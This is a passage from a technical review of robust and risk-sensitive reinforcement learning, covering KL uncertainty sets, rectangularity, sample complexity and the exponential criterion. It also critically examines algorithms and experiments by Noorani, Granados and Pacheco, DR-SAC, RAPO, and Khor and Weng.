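The two sets treat concentrated risk so differently because one limits divergence over the whole trajectory and the other limits it at each transition. Wang, Gadot and colleagues prove that the worst next-state distribution in a KL set multiplies each simulated probability by a factor proportional to exp(−V(s′)/λ), where λ depends on the state and action. The distribution with the lowest mean return in the trajectory ball has the same exponential form, but with λ = 1/|β| at every step. This λ is the rate at which expected return falls per additional nat of divergence. With a single λ for the whole trajectory, the adversary concentrates divergence wherever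 it lowers return most. In the per-step set, each transition has its own limit, and divergence that the adversary cannot use in a harmless state cannot be moved to another.

A per-step set therefore suits small errors that occur everywhere, such as a slightly wrong friction coefficient. A trajectory ball is more cautious if the simulator might be badly wrong at one unknown step.

### Sets that are not rectangular

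Treating every state and action separately can make a robust MDP too pessimistic. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which the starting state has two actions. One action leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth 0, and both states lead back to the start. The agent knows that exactly one action is good but not which one.

The smallest set that contains both environments and is rectangular over state–action pairs also contains an environment where both actions lead to the bad state. Every policy's worst-case return over this set is therefore 0, even though each original environment has an action that works. If the adversary must pick one of the two original environments, a policy that chooses its action by coin toss each time earns 2.37 points at γ = 0.9. A policy that remembers the first result and then repeats or switches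 its action earns 4.29. Without rectangularity, the best policy may need memory, because the agent can tell from earlier transitions which environment it is in. A robot facing unknown friction could likewise learn about the friction from its first push.

Some researchers use a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but shares a budget among that state's actions. In the KL version that Ho and colleagues study, the divergences of all actions in a state must add up to at most κ. The Bellman equation still works, and an optimal policy needs no memory, but it may have to choose actions at random. A friction coefficient shared by the whole table violates even this condition, because it links different states. Ho and colleagues report that, according to recent work, these two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow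 this step-by-step calculation for every reward function.

For arbitrary convex sets, even finding the worst mean return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case. Ho and colleagues credit this result to Wiesemann and colleagues (2013). Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a policy evaluation. That problem asks whether a network of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once.

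Each of n junctions is a state, and the agent has no choice of action. The adversary sets the probabilities of moving along the streets, but the probabilities of moving into each junction must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of moving out. The agent starts at junction A and earns a point whenever it is there, so the adversary tries to delay each new visit to A. The constraint on arrivals keeps the average time between visits at or below n steps. Variation around that average only helps the agent, because discounting makes an early visit gain more than a late one loses. The agent's discounted return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can hold it to that value only if a Hamiltonian cycle exists. For ten junctions and γ = 0.9, the lowest return is 1.535 if there is a cycle and higher if there is not. A fast method that always found the lowest return could also be used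 to decide quickly whether a cycle exists.

The condition on arrivals makes the problem hard because it prevents the adversary from choosing the transitions out of each junction separately. The environments in a trajectory ball share a budget, so they do not form a rectangular set either. The theorem rules out a method that works for every shared constraint, but it concerns convex sets in general, so it does not prove that the problem is hard for trajectory balls.

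Noorani and colleagues' bounds let the adversary choose the probabilities of whole trajectories, which avoids the difficulty. The mean return is linear in these probabilities and the KL ball is convex, so the worst case is easy to find. As a function of transition probabilities, the mean return is a sum of long products, and the problem is no longer convex. Suppose two pushes always succeed in one environment and always fail in another. In an equal mixture of the two trajectory distributions, both pushes succeed half the time and both fail otherwise. If the cube's state is the same before each push, no single set of transition probabilities can produce this mixture, because the outcome of the second push would have to depend on the outcome of the first. The trajectory ball may include such mixtures, which makes its certificates easy to compute but sometimes lower than the true worst case.

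### Risk-sensitive and robust MDPs

Charging the adversary a price for divergence, instead of giving it a fixed budget, removes the link between states. At each step it only has to weigh the damage done by a change against the price of that change. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proves that this version of a robust MDP is equivalent to maximising the exponential criterion. In the notation used here, with negative β and a fixed number of steps, the policy that maximises J_β also maximises

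min over P̂ of { E_ρ̂[R] + (1/|β|) E_ρ̂[ Σₜ D( P̂(· | sₜ, aₜ), P(· | sₜ, aₜ) ) ] }.

The proof applies the duality to each transition in turn, from the last to the first. By the chain rule, the expected sum is the trajectory divergence when the initial distribution is the same, so the equivalence is a step-by-step form of the duality from the section on the lowest expected return. Osogami notes that control theorists, including Petersen and colleagues, had already discussed the duality. The new part was the link between the duality and uncertain transition probabilities in an MDP, two subjects that had developed independently.

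Osogami's formulas multiply the divergence by the risk parameter where they should divide by it. The paper works with costs and a positive risk parameter, and defines the entropic risk measure with the factor 1/parameter in front of the logarithm. For the running example at |β| = 0.01, the correct penalty is 100 points per nat, which gives the J_β of 422.5 from the earlier table. At the printed penalty of 0.01 points per nat, the adversary could make every run fail with almost no penalty, and the result would be 100.04. The error does not affect the equivalence.

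The equivalence also gives a way to find robust policies, because a backward calculation solves the exponential problem. But one still has to search for the β that corresponds to a given budget.

Osogami proves a similar result for sets that limit probability ratios instead of KL divergence. If no next state may become more than M times as likely as in simulation, the matching risk measure averages the worst outcomes at every step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) show in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the conditional value at risk of the total cost, which is the average cost of the worst runs, equals the worst-case expected cost under a budget for modelling errors. Ratio limits, like KL limits, therefore have both a per-step and a whole-trajectory version.

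Later papers extended the link to other risk measures. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) apply a risk measure at every step and connect the result to distributionally robust MDPs with general state spaces and unbounded costs. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) proves an equivalence for the broad class of convex risk measures in infinite-horizon discounted tasks, and recommends the penalised version especially when the uncertainty set cannot be stated explicitly.

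With discounting, however, a step-by-step criterion differs from J_β. If the same exponential average replaces the ordinary one in every Bellman update, the adversary's penalty for a nat of divergence at step t is only γ^(t+1)/|β| points, because the update discounts the penalty along with the rewards. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a nat at step 500 is less than 1% of its undiscounted value. J_β applies the full penalty of 1/|β| points per nat at every step, as the trajectory ball requires.

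### How many samples a robust policy needs

If a designer has a simulator but no formula for its transition probabilities, the robust Bellman equation has to use estimates. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ask how many simulated transitions are needed to find a policy whose worst-case value is within η of the best possible. Their simulator can sample a transition from any state and action, and rewards are between 0 and 1 per step.

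Let N be the number of state–action pairs and p the smallest positive transition probability. For κ below 1, the required number of samples is at most about

N / ((1 − γ)³ η²) · [ 1 + min{ exp(κ/p), √κ/p, 1/p } + √κ/(1 − γ) ],

ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor in front is the best possible number for an ordinary MDP, and the bracket is the extra cost of robustness. For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, the bracket is about 111 at κ = 0.01. The previous best bound would put 100,000 in its place. At κ = 0.0001 the bracket is only about 3, so a robust policy takes roughly as many samples as an ordinary one.

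Rare transitions matter because the adversary can make them much more common. An outcome that the simulator produces once in 1,000 tries barely affects the ordinary mean, but if it leads to disaster, an error in its estimated probability can greatly change the worst case.

When κ ≥ log(1/p), or 6.9 nats in this example, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst next state, however unlikely that state is in simulation. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, and no longer has to estimate their probabilities. This takes about 1/p samples per state–action pair, regardless of η. Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For smaller radii, their lower bounds leave a gap of at most a factor of 100 in the example.

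These numbers apply to searching all policies for a good one, in a problem small enough to list every state. Certifying one finished policy takes much less computation. The earlier binomial certificate used 1,000 runs, a number that does not grow with the number of states.

The per-step set suits tasks that never end and do not discount rewards, because any persistent error makes the trajectory divergence infinite. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* evaluates policies by their long-run reward per step and learns one from about N h²/(p² η²) samples, where h measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run. For KL sets, the analysis restricts the radius so that the adversary cannot remove any transition. Removing an outcome with probability 0.01 creates a KL divergence of only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If that outcome was the only way out of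 a bad region, the agent would never leave it.

### Failure probabilities in a robust MDP

The per-step set can also yield a limit on the probability of a bad run, the kind of guarantee that Noorani and colleagues want. Lu and Yi obtain such a limit for chance-constrained MDPs, in which a run's total discounted cost must stay below a threshold with a given probability.

They add the remaining cost allowance b to the state. Each action uses up part of the allowance, and a run fails once b drops below zero. Let F_t(s, b) be the highest failure probability from state s with allowance b at step t. It satisfies

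F_t(s, b) = max_q Σ_s′ q(s′) F_{t+1}(s′, b′),

where b′ is the allowance left after the policy's action, and q ranges over the KL set for that state and action. At the last step, F is 1 if the allowance is negative and 0 otherwise. This is a robust Bellman equation with a failure probability in place of the mean return. For a threshold on the return, b would be the number of points still needed to exceed ξ. In the handover example, the equation gives the limit of 4.3%. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the starting allowance down and every cost up, so rounding can only raise the calculated failure probability.

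In their setting, the samples come from the system the policy will control, not from a simulator, so the data also determine the radius. For n samples per state–action pair, at most d possible next states and an error probability of ζ, it is

κ = [ (d − 1) log(n + 1) + log(N/ζ) ] / n.

With five possible next states, 1,000 state–action pairs and ζ = 0.05, 10,000 samples per pair give κ = 0.0047. Over 100 steps, that allows a trajectory divergence of up to 0.47 nats. Reducing this limit to 0.05 nats would take about 113,000 samples per pair. Because the estimated distribution comes first in this divergence, the set can include distributions that give probability to next states not yet seen in the data.

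The inclusion result reduces the number of samples the method needs. By Pinsker's inequality, a trajectory divergence of Hκ changes any probability by at most √(Hκ/2), so κ ≤ 2m²/H guarantees that the estimated failure probability is within m of the true one. Since κ shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of samples per pair, n must grow as H/m². Adding up a separate error of √(κ/2) for every step would require κ ≤ 2m²/H² and therefore H times as many samples, or 100 times as many for 100 steps.

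Lu and Yi's full result for learning a policy has the same form. Up to logarithms, the total number of samples is

N [ 1/((1 − γ)³ η²) + 1/((1 − γ) m²) ],

where 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of H. The first term is the usual cost of finding a policy within η of the best, and the second is the cost of checking the failure probability. The comparison is with the best policy that meets the safety requirement with a margin m to spare. A matching lower bound shows that both terms are necessary.

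A learner could therefore satisfy a limit on failures without many more samples than an ordinary MDP requires, provided m is not too small. The computation may still be intractable. Lu and Yi assume that a planner can find a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the check, but do not claim that any planner can do so in polynomial time.

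## Training policies for this kind of robustness, and what the experiments show

A planner cannot work through every state of a robot arm with continuous joint positions, so engineers usually train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters along an estimated gradient. Noorani and colleagues train on J_β with a negative β. For a fixed β, each one-point increase in J_β lowers the certified δ by 1/(R_max − ξ), which is one percentage point in the running example. Raising J_β from 476.2 to 481.2 at β = −0.0035 would lower the δ for ξ = 400 and ε = 0.05 from 38.1% to 33.1%.

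This δ comes from the reverse Markov inequality and is looser than the exact one. The trained policy may need a different ε from the policy it replaces.

### Risk-sensitive REINFORCE

For training, Noorani and colleagues drop the logarithm and maximise (1/β) E[exp(βR)], which has the same best policy. They start from REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that runs a full episode and then makes each action more or less probable according to the rewards that followed it:

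θ ← θ + α R_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, α for the step size and R_t for the discounted reward from step t onward. The gradient ∇log π(a_t | s_t) points in the direction that makes action a_t more probable. The risk-sensitive version, R-REINFORCE, replaces R_t with an exponential:

θ ← θ + α (1/β) exp(βR_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t).

The full algorithm also multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. If β is negative, the return-based multiplier is also negative, and each action becomes less probable after the policy takes it. At β = −0.0035, this multiplier is −201 after a return of 100 and −50 after a return of 500. Since the probabilities must add up to one, probability shifts from actions that lead to 100 points to actions that usually lead to 500.

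Policy-gradient algorithms often subtract a baseline from R_t, such as the average return from the current state, which reduces noise without changing the average update. Noorani and colleagues argue that the exponential supplies a baseline of its own, because

(1/β) exp(βR_t) = 1/β + R_t + βR_t²/2 + …

and everything except R_t can serve as the baseline. But a baseline must not depend on the action, and the terms in R_t² and higher powers do. They change the objective, as a risk-averse criterion should. Only the constant 1/β is a true baseline, and it reduces noise only if it roughly cancels the average return. At β = −0.0035 it subtracts 286 points, which helps when returns are near 480. At β = −0.0001 it subtracts 10,000, which makes the updates much noisier.

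### Dropping past rewards from the gradient

Ordinary REINFORCE can ignore rewards from before step t. They are an added term that the action at step t cannot affect, so their contribution to the update averages to zero. In the exponential they are a factor instead:

exp(βR) = exp(β × rewards before t) · exp(β × rewards from t onward).

In their appendix, Noorani and colleagues argue that the past rewards are independent of the gradient at step t. They replace the first factor with its average and treat that average as a constant. This step is invalid because both factors depend on the state at step t, so the average of their product is not the product of their averages. For example, a robot that has already lost points may also be in a worse position. The average of the first factor also varies with t, so it cannot come outside the sum over steps.

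The error can reverse the update. Suppose, for example, that half of all episodes begin with an event worth 400 points and the other half with one worth nothing. The policy then chooses between a fast push and a slow one, and its network is too simple to use different probabilities in the two cases.

| | Fast push adds | Slow push adds |
|---|---|---|
| After 400 points | 100 | 0 |
| After 0 points | 0 | 80 |

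The total return is 500 or 0 with the fast push and 400 or 80 with the slow push. At β = −0.01, J_β is 68.6 for the fast push and 145.3 for the slow push, so training should favour the slow push. The shortened update uses only the later rewards. On those rewards, the exponential criterion is 38.0 for the fast push and 32.2 for the slow push, so the update makes the fast push steadily more probable.

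Without discounting, the shortcut is harmless if the network can choose separately for every state and step, because the missing factor then only rescales each state's update. Real networks don't meet this condition because they share parameters between states. Discounting adds a further discrepancy because R_t is discounted from step t instead of from the start of the episode, which makes late decisions more risk-averse than J_β requires.

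An earlier line of the same derivation uses exp(βR) for the whole episode at every step, which avoids both problems but makes the updates noisier. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) derives a correct formula that does not need whole trajectories. The formula weights each state by how often runs would visit it under ρ_β, the adversary's best choice in the duality. The correct gradient therefore gives more weight to states visited often in the worst case, and dropping past rewards loses part of that weighting.

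Noorani and colleagues also give a proof that the parameters of R-REINFORCE converge for small enough β. The proof assumes that the gradient always points towards the best parameters. They treat this as a consequence of those parameters being optimal, but it requires something like a concave objective, and objectives are not generally concave when the policy is a neural network.

### The online actor-critic

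The second algorithm, R-AC, updates the policy after every step instead of waiting for the episode to end. One network, the actor, chooses actions. Another, the critic, estimates

V̄(s) = E[ exp(β × discounted rewards from s onward) ].

An ordinary Bellman equation adds the present reward to the value of the next state. Here the exponential turns the sum into a product:

V̄(s) ≈ E[ exp(β r(s, a)) · V̄(s′)^γ ].

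Noorani and colleagues prefer this form to its logarithm, which involves the log of an average over next states. A single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of that average but a biased estimate of its log.

After each step the algorithm calculates the target y = exp(βr) · V̄(s′)^γ and the error e = y − V̄(s). The critic moves V̄(s) towards y. The actor should change by

θ ← θ + α (e/β) ∇log π(a | s).

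Both the journal version and the preprint divide by |β| instead, which reverses the actor's update when β is negative. Suppose the running example depends on a single decision. At β = −0.0035, V̄ is 0.189 and a run that returns 100 gives y = 0.705, so e is 0.516. Dividing by β gives −147, which correctly makes the action less probable, but dividing by |β| gives +147, which makes it more probable, so the policy would learn to fail. Since the reported risk-averse policies performed well, the |β| is probably a misprint that doesn't appear in the code.

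The Bellman equation is exact for γ = 1. With discounting, the exact calculation raises exp(βG) to the power γ for each possible later return G and then averages the results. The equation instead averages exp(βG) first and then raises the average to the power γ, which never gives a smaller result. When β is negative, the equation therefore understates the policy's score. As with other discounted step-by-step criteria, the adversary's penalty is smaller for late changes, so the algorithm guards too heavily against them. A certificate should use J_β calculated from simulated returns, not the critic's estimate.

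### Numerical trouble and a remedy

The exponential exp(βR) easily falls outside the range of the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks. At β = −0.3, it is about 10⁻¹³ for a return of 100, but it rounds to zero for returns of 420 and 500, so the algorithm cannot distinguish these two better outcomes. At β = +0.3, a return of 500 makes exp(βR) too large to represent. Noorani and colleagues recommend using the β closest to zero that still affects the policy's attitude to risk.

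Sampling can make estimates of J_β inaccurate even when exp(βR) stays within floating-point range. At β = −0.01, failures make up 2% of runs in the running example but contribute half of the average of exp(βR). A batch of ten runs has an 82% chance of containing no failures, so most batches miss half of the average that determines J_β.

Granados and Pacheco address the numerical problem by having the critic learn the logarithm of V̄. Let x be the critic's output and y the logarithm of the target. The gradient of the squared error then contains the factor exp(x)(exp(x) − exp(y)), which they rewrite as

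exp(x + max(x, y)) · f, with f always between −1 and 1.

Only the first exponential can now become too large or too small. The method subtracts a constant from its exponent and clips extreme values. For x = −50 and y = −49, the original factor is about −6 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest magnitude that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. Subtracting −99 from the exponent changes the factor to about −0.63. Subtracting the same constant across the whole batch doesn't change the direction of the update, but clipping can.

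Their algorithm, rsEAC, also uses a deterministic actor, whose gradient contains no exponential. To learn from stored data, it weights states by how often they occur in the data instead of under ρ_β, and it drops another term that is hard to estimate. Granados and Pacheco prove that this approximate update still improves the policy if the policy has separate parameters for each state. With a neural network, the update may have the same kind of fault as the shortcut in R-REINFORCE.

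The changes improved stability. On Cart-Pole, an agent that learned the exponential directly found an optimal policy at only one of four values of β (−1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1), while an agent with the new critic found one at all four. In a small grid with a cliff and random slips, even an agent that used a simple table of values could not reach its goal at β = −10.

The main comparison used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, which could move left or right for the same reward. In one region, Granados and Pacheco added random rewards with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, or 7 for Ant. A risk-averse robot should stay out of that region, even though entering it doesn't change the average reward. Over ten seeds, rsEAC rarely entered the region and earned more reward than R-AC on every robot. It performed better on Ant than a method that penalises the variance of rewards,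 and about as well on the other two robots. The transition probabilities stayed the same throughout, so these tests measured risk aversion under random rewards, not robustness to changed transition probabilities.

### Cart-Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander

Noorani and colleagues compared their algorithms with ordinary REINFORCE and an ordinary actor-critic. Besides Cart-Pole, they used Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum by driving only the joint between the links. The journal version adds Lunar Lander, a simplified rocket landing in wind.

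| Task | Training condition | Test conditions | Training episodes | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | pole length 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Acrobot | first link 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | wind strength 5 | 10 to 15 | 1,750 | 16 |

They trained each algorithm with ten random seeds and chose the best-performing learning rate from four or five candidates. In Cart-Pole and Acrobot, they ran 1,000 tests per setting and reported the mean return and two tail averages. The more informative tail average is the mean of the worst 10% of returns. The formula for the other averages the lowest 90%, although they describe it as capturing the upper tail.

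In Cart-Pole, R-REINFORCE used β = −0.1 and β = 0.1. At the training pole length of 0.5, R-REINFORCE learned faster than ordinary REINFORCE, but their mean and tail averages did not differ significantly. As the pole length moved away from 0.5, the worst-10% average of ordinary REINFORCE fell quickly. Both versions of R-REINFORCE stayed stable over a wider range of lengths, and the risk-averse version did best.

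The actor-critic results were similar. The ordinary version needed 5,000 training episodes to perform about as well as R-AC did after 2,000, and its tail average fell as the pole grew longer. Positive β improved robustness slightly and negative β improved it considerably. Across values from −0.01 to 0.01, the sign of β mattered more than its exact size. Noorani and colleagues give the size of these gains only in plots.

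The Acrobot results gave less support for this approach. Ordinary REINFORCE did not solve the task without a baseline but performed nearly as well as R-REINFORCE with one, which suggests that some of the exponential's benefit came from easier learning. Risk-averse R-REINFORCE was again the most stable when the link length changed. Among the actor-critics, the risk-averse version was more robust only for small changes. The stated values of β also differ between the learning curves and the robustness plots, so it is unclear whether both describe the same policies.

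In Lunar Lander, only the risk-averse actor-critic learned an acceptable policy, with an average score near the 200 points that count as solving the task. The ordinary version did not learn to land. This is evidence that the exponential criterion can help learning, but we cannot tell how much robustness it adds without a working ordinary policy for comparison.

### What these experiments say about the definition

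None of the experiments tests (ξ, δ, ε)-robustness. Noorani and colleagues did not measure the divergence between the training and test environments or compare a certified δ with an observed failure rate. As explained earlier, no finite ε would cover the tests in the standard, deterministic version of Cart-Pole. The same is true of Acrobot, because Gymnasium's optional torque noise is zero by default. Noorani and colleagues do not mention adding any noise.

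The tail averages also pool results from policies trained with different seeds, whereas δ concerns repeated runs of one policy. With ten seeds, a single badly trained policy supplies 10% of the results and can determine the whole worst-10% average. An improvement in that average may therefore mean that training fails less often, not that each policy has become more robust. An engineer could get much the same benefit by training several policies and discarding the bad ones.

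At least one of the β values in the actor-critic experiments, −0.001, also seems too small to give much protection against changed transition probabilities. Cart-Pole gives one point per step, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted return lies between 0 and 100. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on exponential averages, J_β is then at most |β| × 100²/8 below the mean return, which is 1.25 points for β = −0.001. The worst-case distribution is at most 0.00125 nats from the simulated one. The discounted recursion may widen the gap somewhat, but the objective is still almost the ordinary mean. If such a small β greatly improved robustness, it more likely did so by changing how the networks learned, for example through the scale of the critic's output, than by protecting against a KL ball.

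A fairly simple way to test the certificate directly would be to add noise to Cart-Pole, fix a trained policy and calculate δ for a chosen ξ and ε. One could then change the noise distribution until the trajectory divergence reached ε and count failures, which would show whether the certificate held and by what margin. Repeating this with an ordinary policy would show whether training on J_β had improved the guarantee.

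### Training against per-step KL sets

Other researchers build the adversary into training through the robust Bellman equation. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that rewards a policy for high returns and varied actions. DR-SAC trains from a fixed dataset and limits how far the adversary can change each transition distribution, measured by KL divergence.

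The robust Bellman update requires searching for the best λ at every state and action. Cui and colleagues instead train one network to predict λ for all of them, which took less than 2% as long as the separate searches and gave similar robustness. The update also needs several possible next states for each action, but the dataset normally contains only one. They produce the others by training a variational autoencoder, a network that generates samples resembling its training data.

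In a deterministic simulator, an accurate model would predict a single next state. The robust update would then equal the ordinary one, because a KL ball of finite radius around that prediction contains no other distribution. Any added robustness comes from the spread of the next states the autoencoder predicts, which reflects its errors as well as real randomness. The nominal radius is therefore a poor guide to how large a physical change the policy can tolerate.

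Cui and colleagues tested DR-SAC on five simulated tasks, averaging 50 episodes per setting:

- In Pendulum, it scored 35% more than soft actor-critic when the pendulum's length changed by 20%.
- In Lunar Lander, it averaged 240 points when engine power changed by 20%, while every other method fell below 180.
- In HalfCheetah, it stayed above 6,300 points when a joint's damping varied by up to 50%, while soft actor-critic fell below 5,950.

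The headline result for DR-SAC is a reward 9.8 times that of soft actor-critic, in Lunar Lander with engine power reduced by 30%. Lunar Lander scores can be negative, so a ratio can become very large just because the baseline score is near zero. The HalfCheetah gain of about 6% is easier to interpret. DR-SAC also trained much faster than RFQI, an earlier robust method for fixed datasets that uses total variation. Cart-Pole training took 4 minutes instead of 93. Some tests added noise to the observed state, a change that neither the per-step set nor the trajectory ball covers.

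Kim and Sreenath's method, robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), gets its alternative next states from a collection of deterministic simulators with different masses, friction coefficients and other parameters. It gives more weight to the simulators in which the current policy does badly, subject to a KL limit on the weights. As in DR-SAC, a second network predicts the dual parameter for each state and action. RAPO uses this parameter to give more weight to bad next states.

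The limit on the weights is close to the trajectory ball. If each episode used one simulator throughout, the trajectory divergence could not exceed the divergence between the old and new weights, no matter how long the episode lasted. But RAPO samples the next states for its updates separately at each transition, so its adversary can change the friction mid-episode.

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, Kim and Sreenath varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. Training covered 0.8 to 1.2. Over five seeds, RAPO matched PPO (a standard algorithm without an adversary) inside that range and did much better outside it. Removing either the simulator weights or the second network reduced robustness, and removing both reduced it most.

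They also trained a simulated quadrotor to carry a load on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test doubled both limits and the range of random forces. The comparison included PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, EPOpt (which trains on the worst simulated outcomes) and RARL (which trains a second agent to disturb the first).

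| Method | Path error, training range | Path error, harder test | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The path errors leave out crashed flights, which favours the methods that crashed most, so RAPO's advantage is probably larger than the errors show. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they are based on 20 episodes, which cannot produce rates of 12% or 16%, so the rates may be averages over several batches. If RAPO flew only 20 times, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, which is no better than the 12% for domain randomisation.

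The results show that RAPO can handle changes well beyond its training range, but the KL limits do not explain why. The simulators in the collection are deterministic, and a load twice as heavy as the heaviest among them generally leads to next states that none of them can produce. The harder test was therefore outside the set that RAPO optimises for.

### Choosing among trained policies

A KL ball can also help an engineer choose among many saved policies after training. Khor and Weng simulate each policy and estimate how often it visits each state in the long run. They calculate the lowest average reward under any state distribution within a KL limit k of that estimate, and rank the policies by this worst case. The ball contains distributions over single states, not whole trajectories, so k is not the same quantity as the ε in Noorani's definition.

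To make the calculation easier, they replace the KL divergence with an upper bound, Σ ρ²/q − 1, where q is the simulated distribution and ρ the changed one. For moderate k, the worst case is then simply

mean − √k × standard deviation.

The method thus favors policies with less variable rewards, and k sets how strongly. With k = 0.05, it gives 472.4 points for the returns in the running example. The minimum over the KL ball is lower, at 461.9, because the ball contains some distributions that the replacement constraint excludes. The result can therefore be used to rank policies, but not as a guaranteed lower bound over the ball.

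Khor and Weng also state a theorem that the worst-case ranking is at least as likely to be correct as the ranking by simulated mean, but this cannot hold in general. Suppose the simulator is perfect, and compare the policy from the running example with one that always returns 480 points. The first has the higher real mean, 485.6, and the simulated means rank the two correctly. The worst-case scores, 472.4 and 480, reverse the order. The proof relies on the claim that moving to the worst case reduces the variance of performance, but in the running example the variance more than doubles, from 3,505 to about 7,700.

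A worst-case ranking may still work better in practice if policies with variable rewards tend to lose more on the real robot. Khor and Weng report that the worst-case score predicted real-world performance more reliably than direct simulator estimates did. Their experiments included hardware, unlike the tests of R-AC, DR-SAC and RAPO described here.
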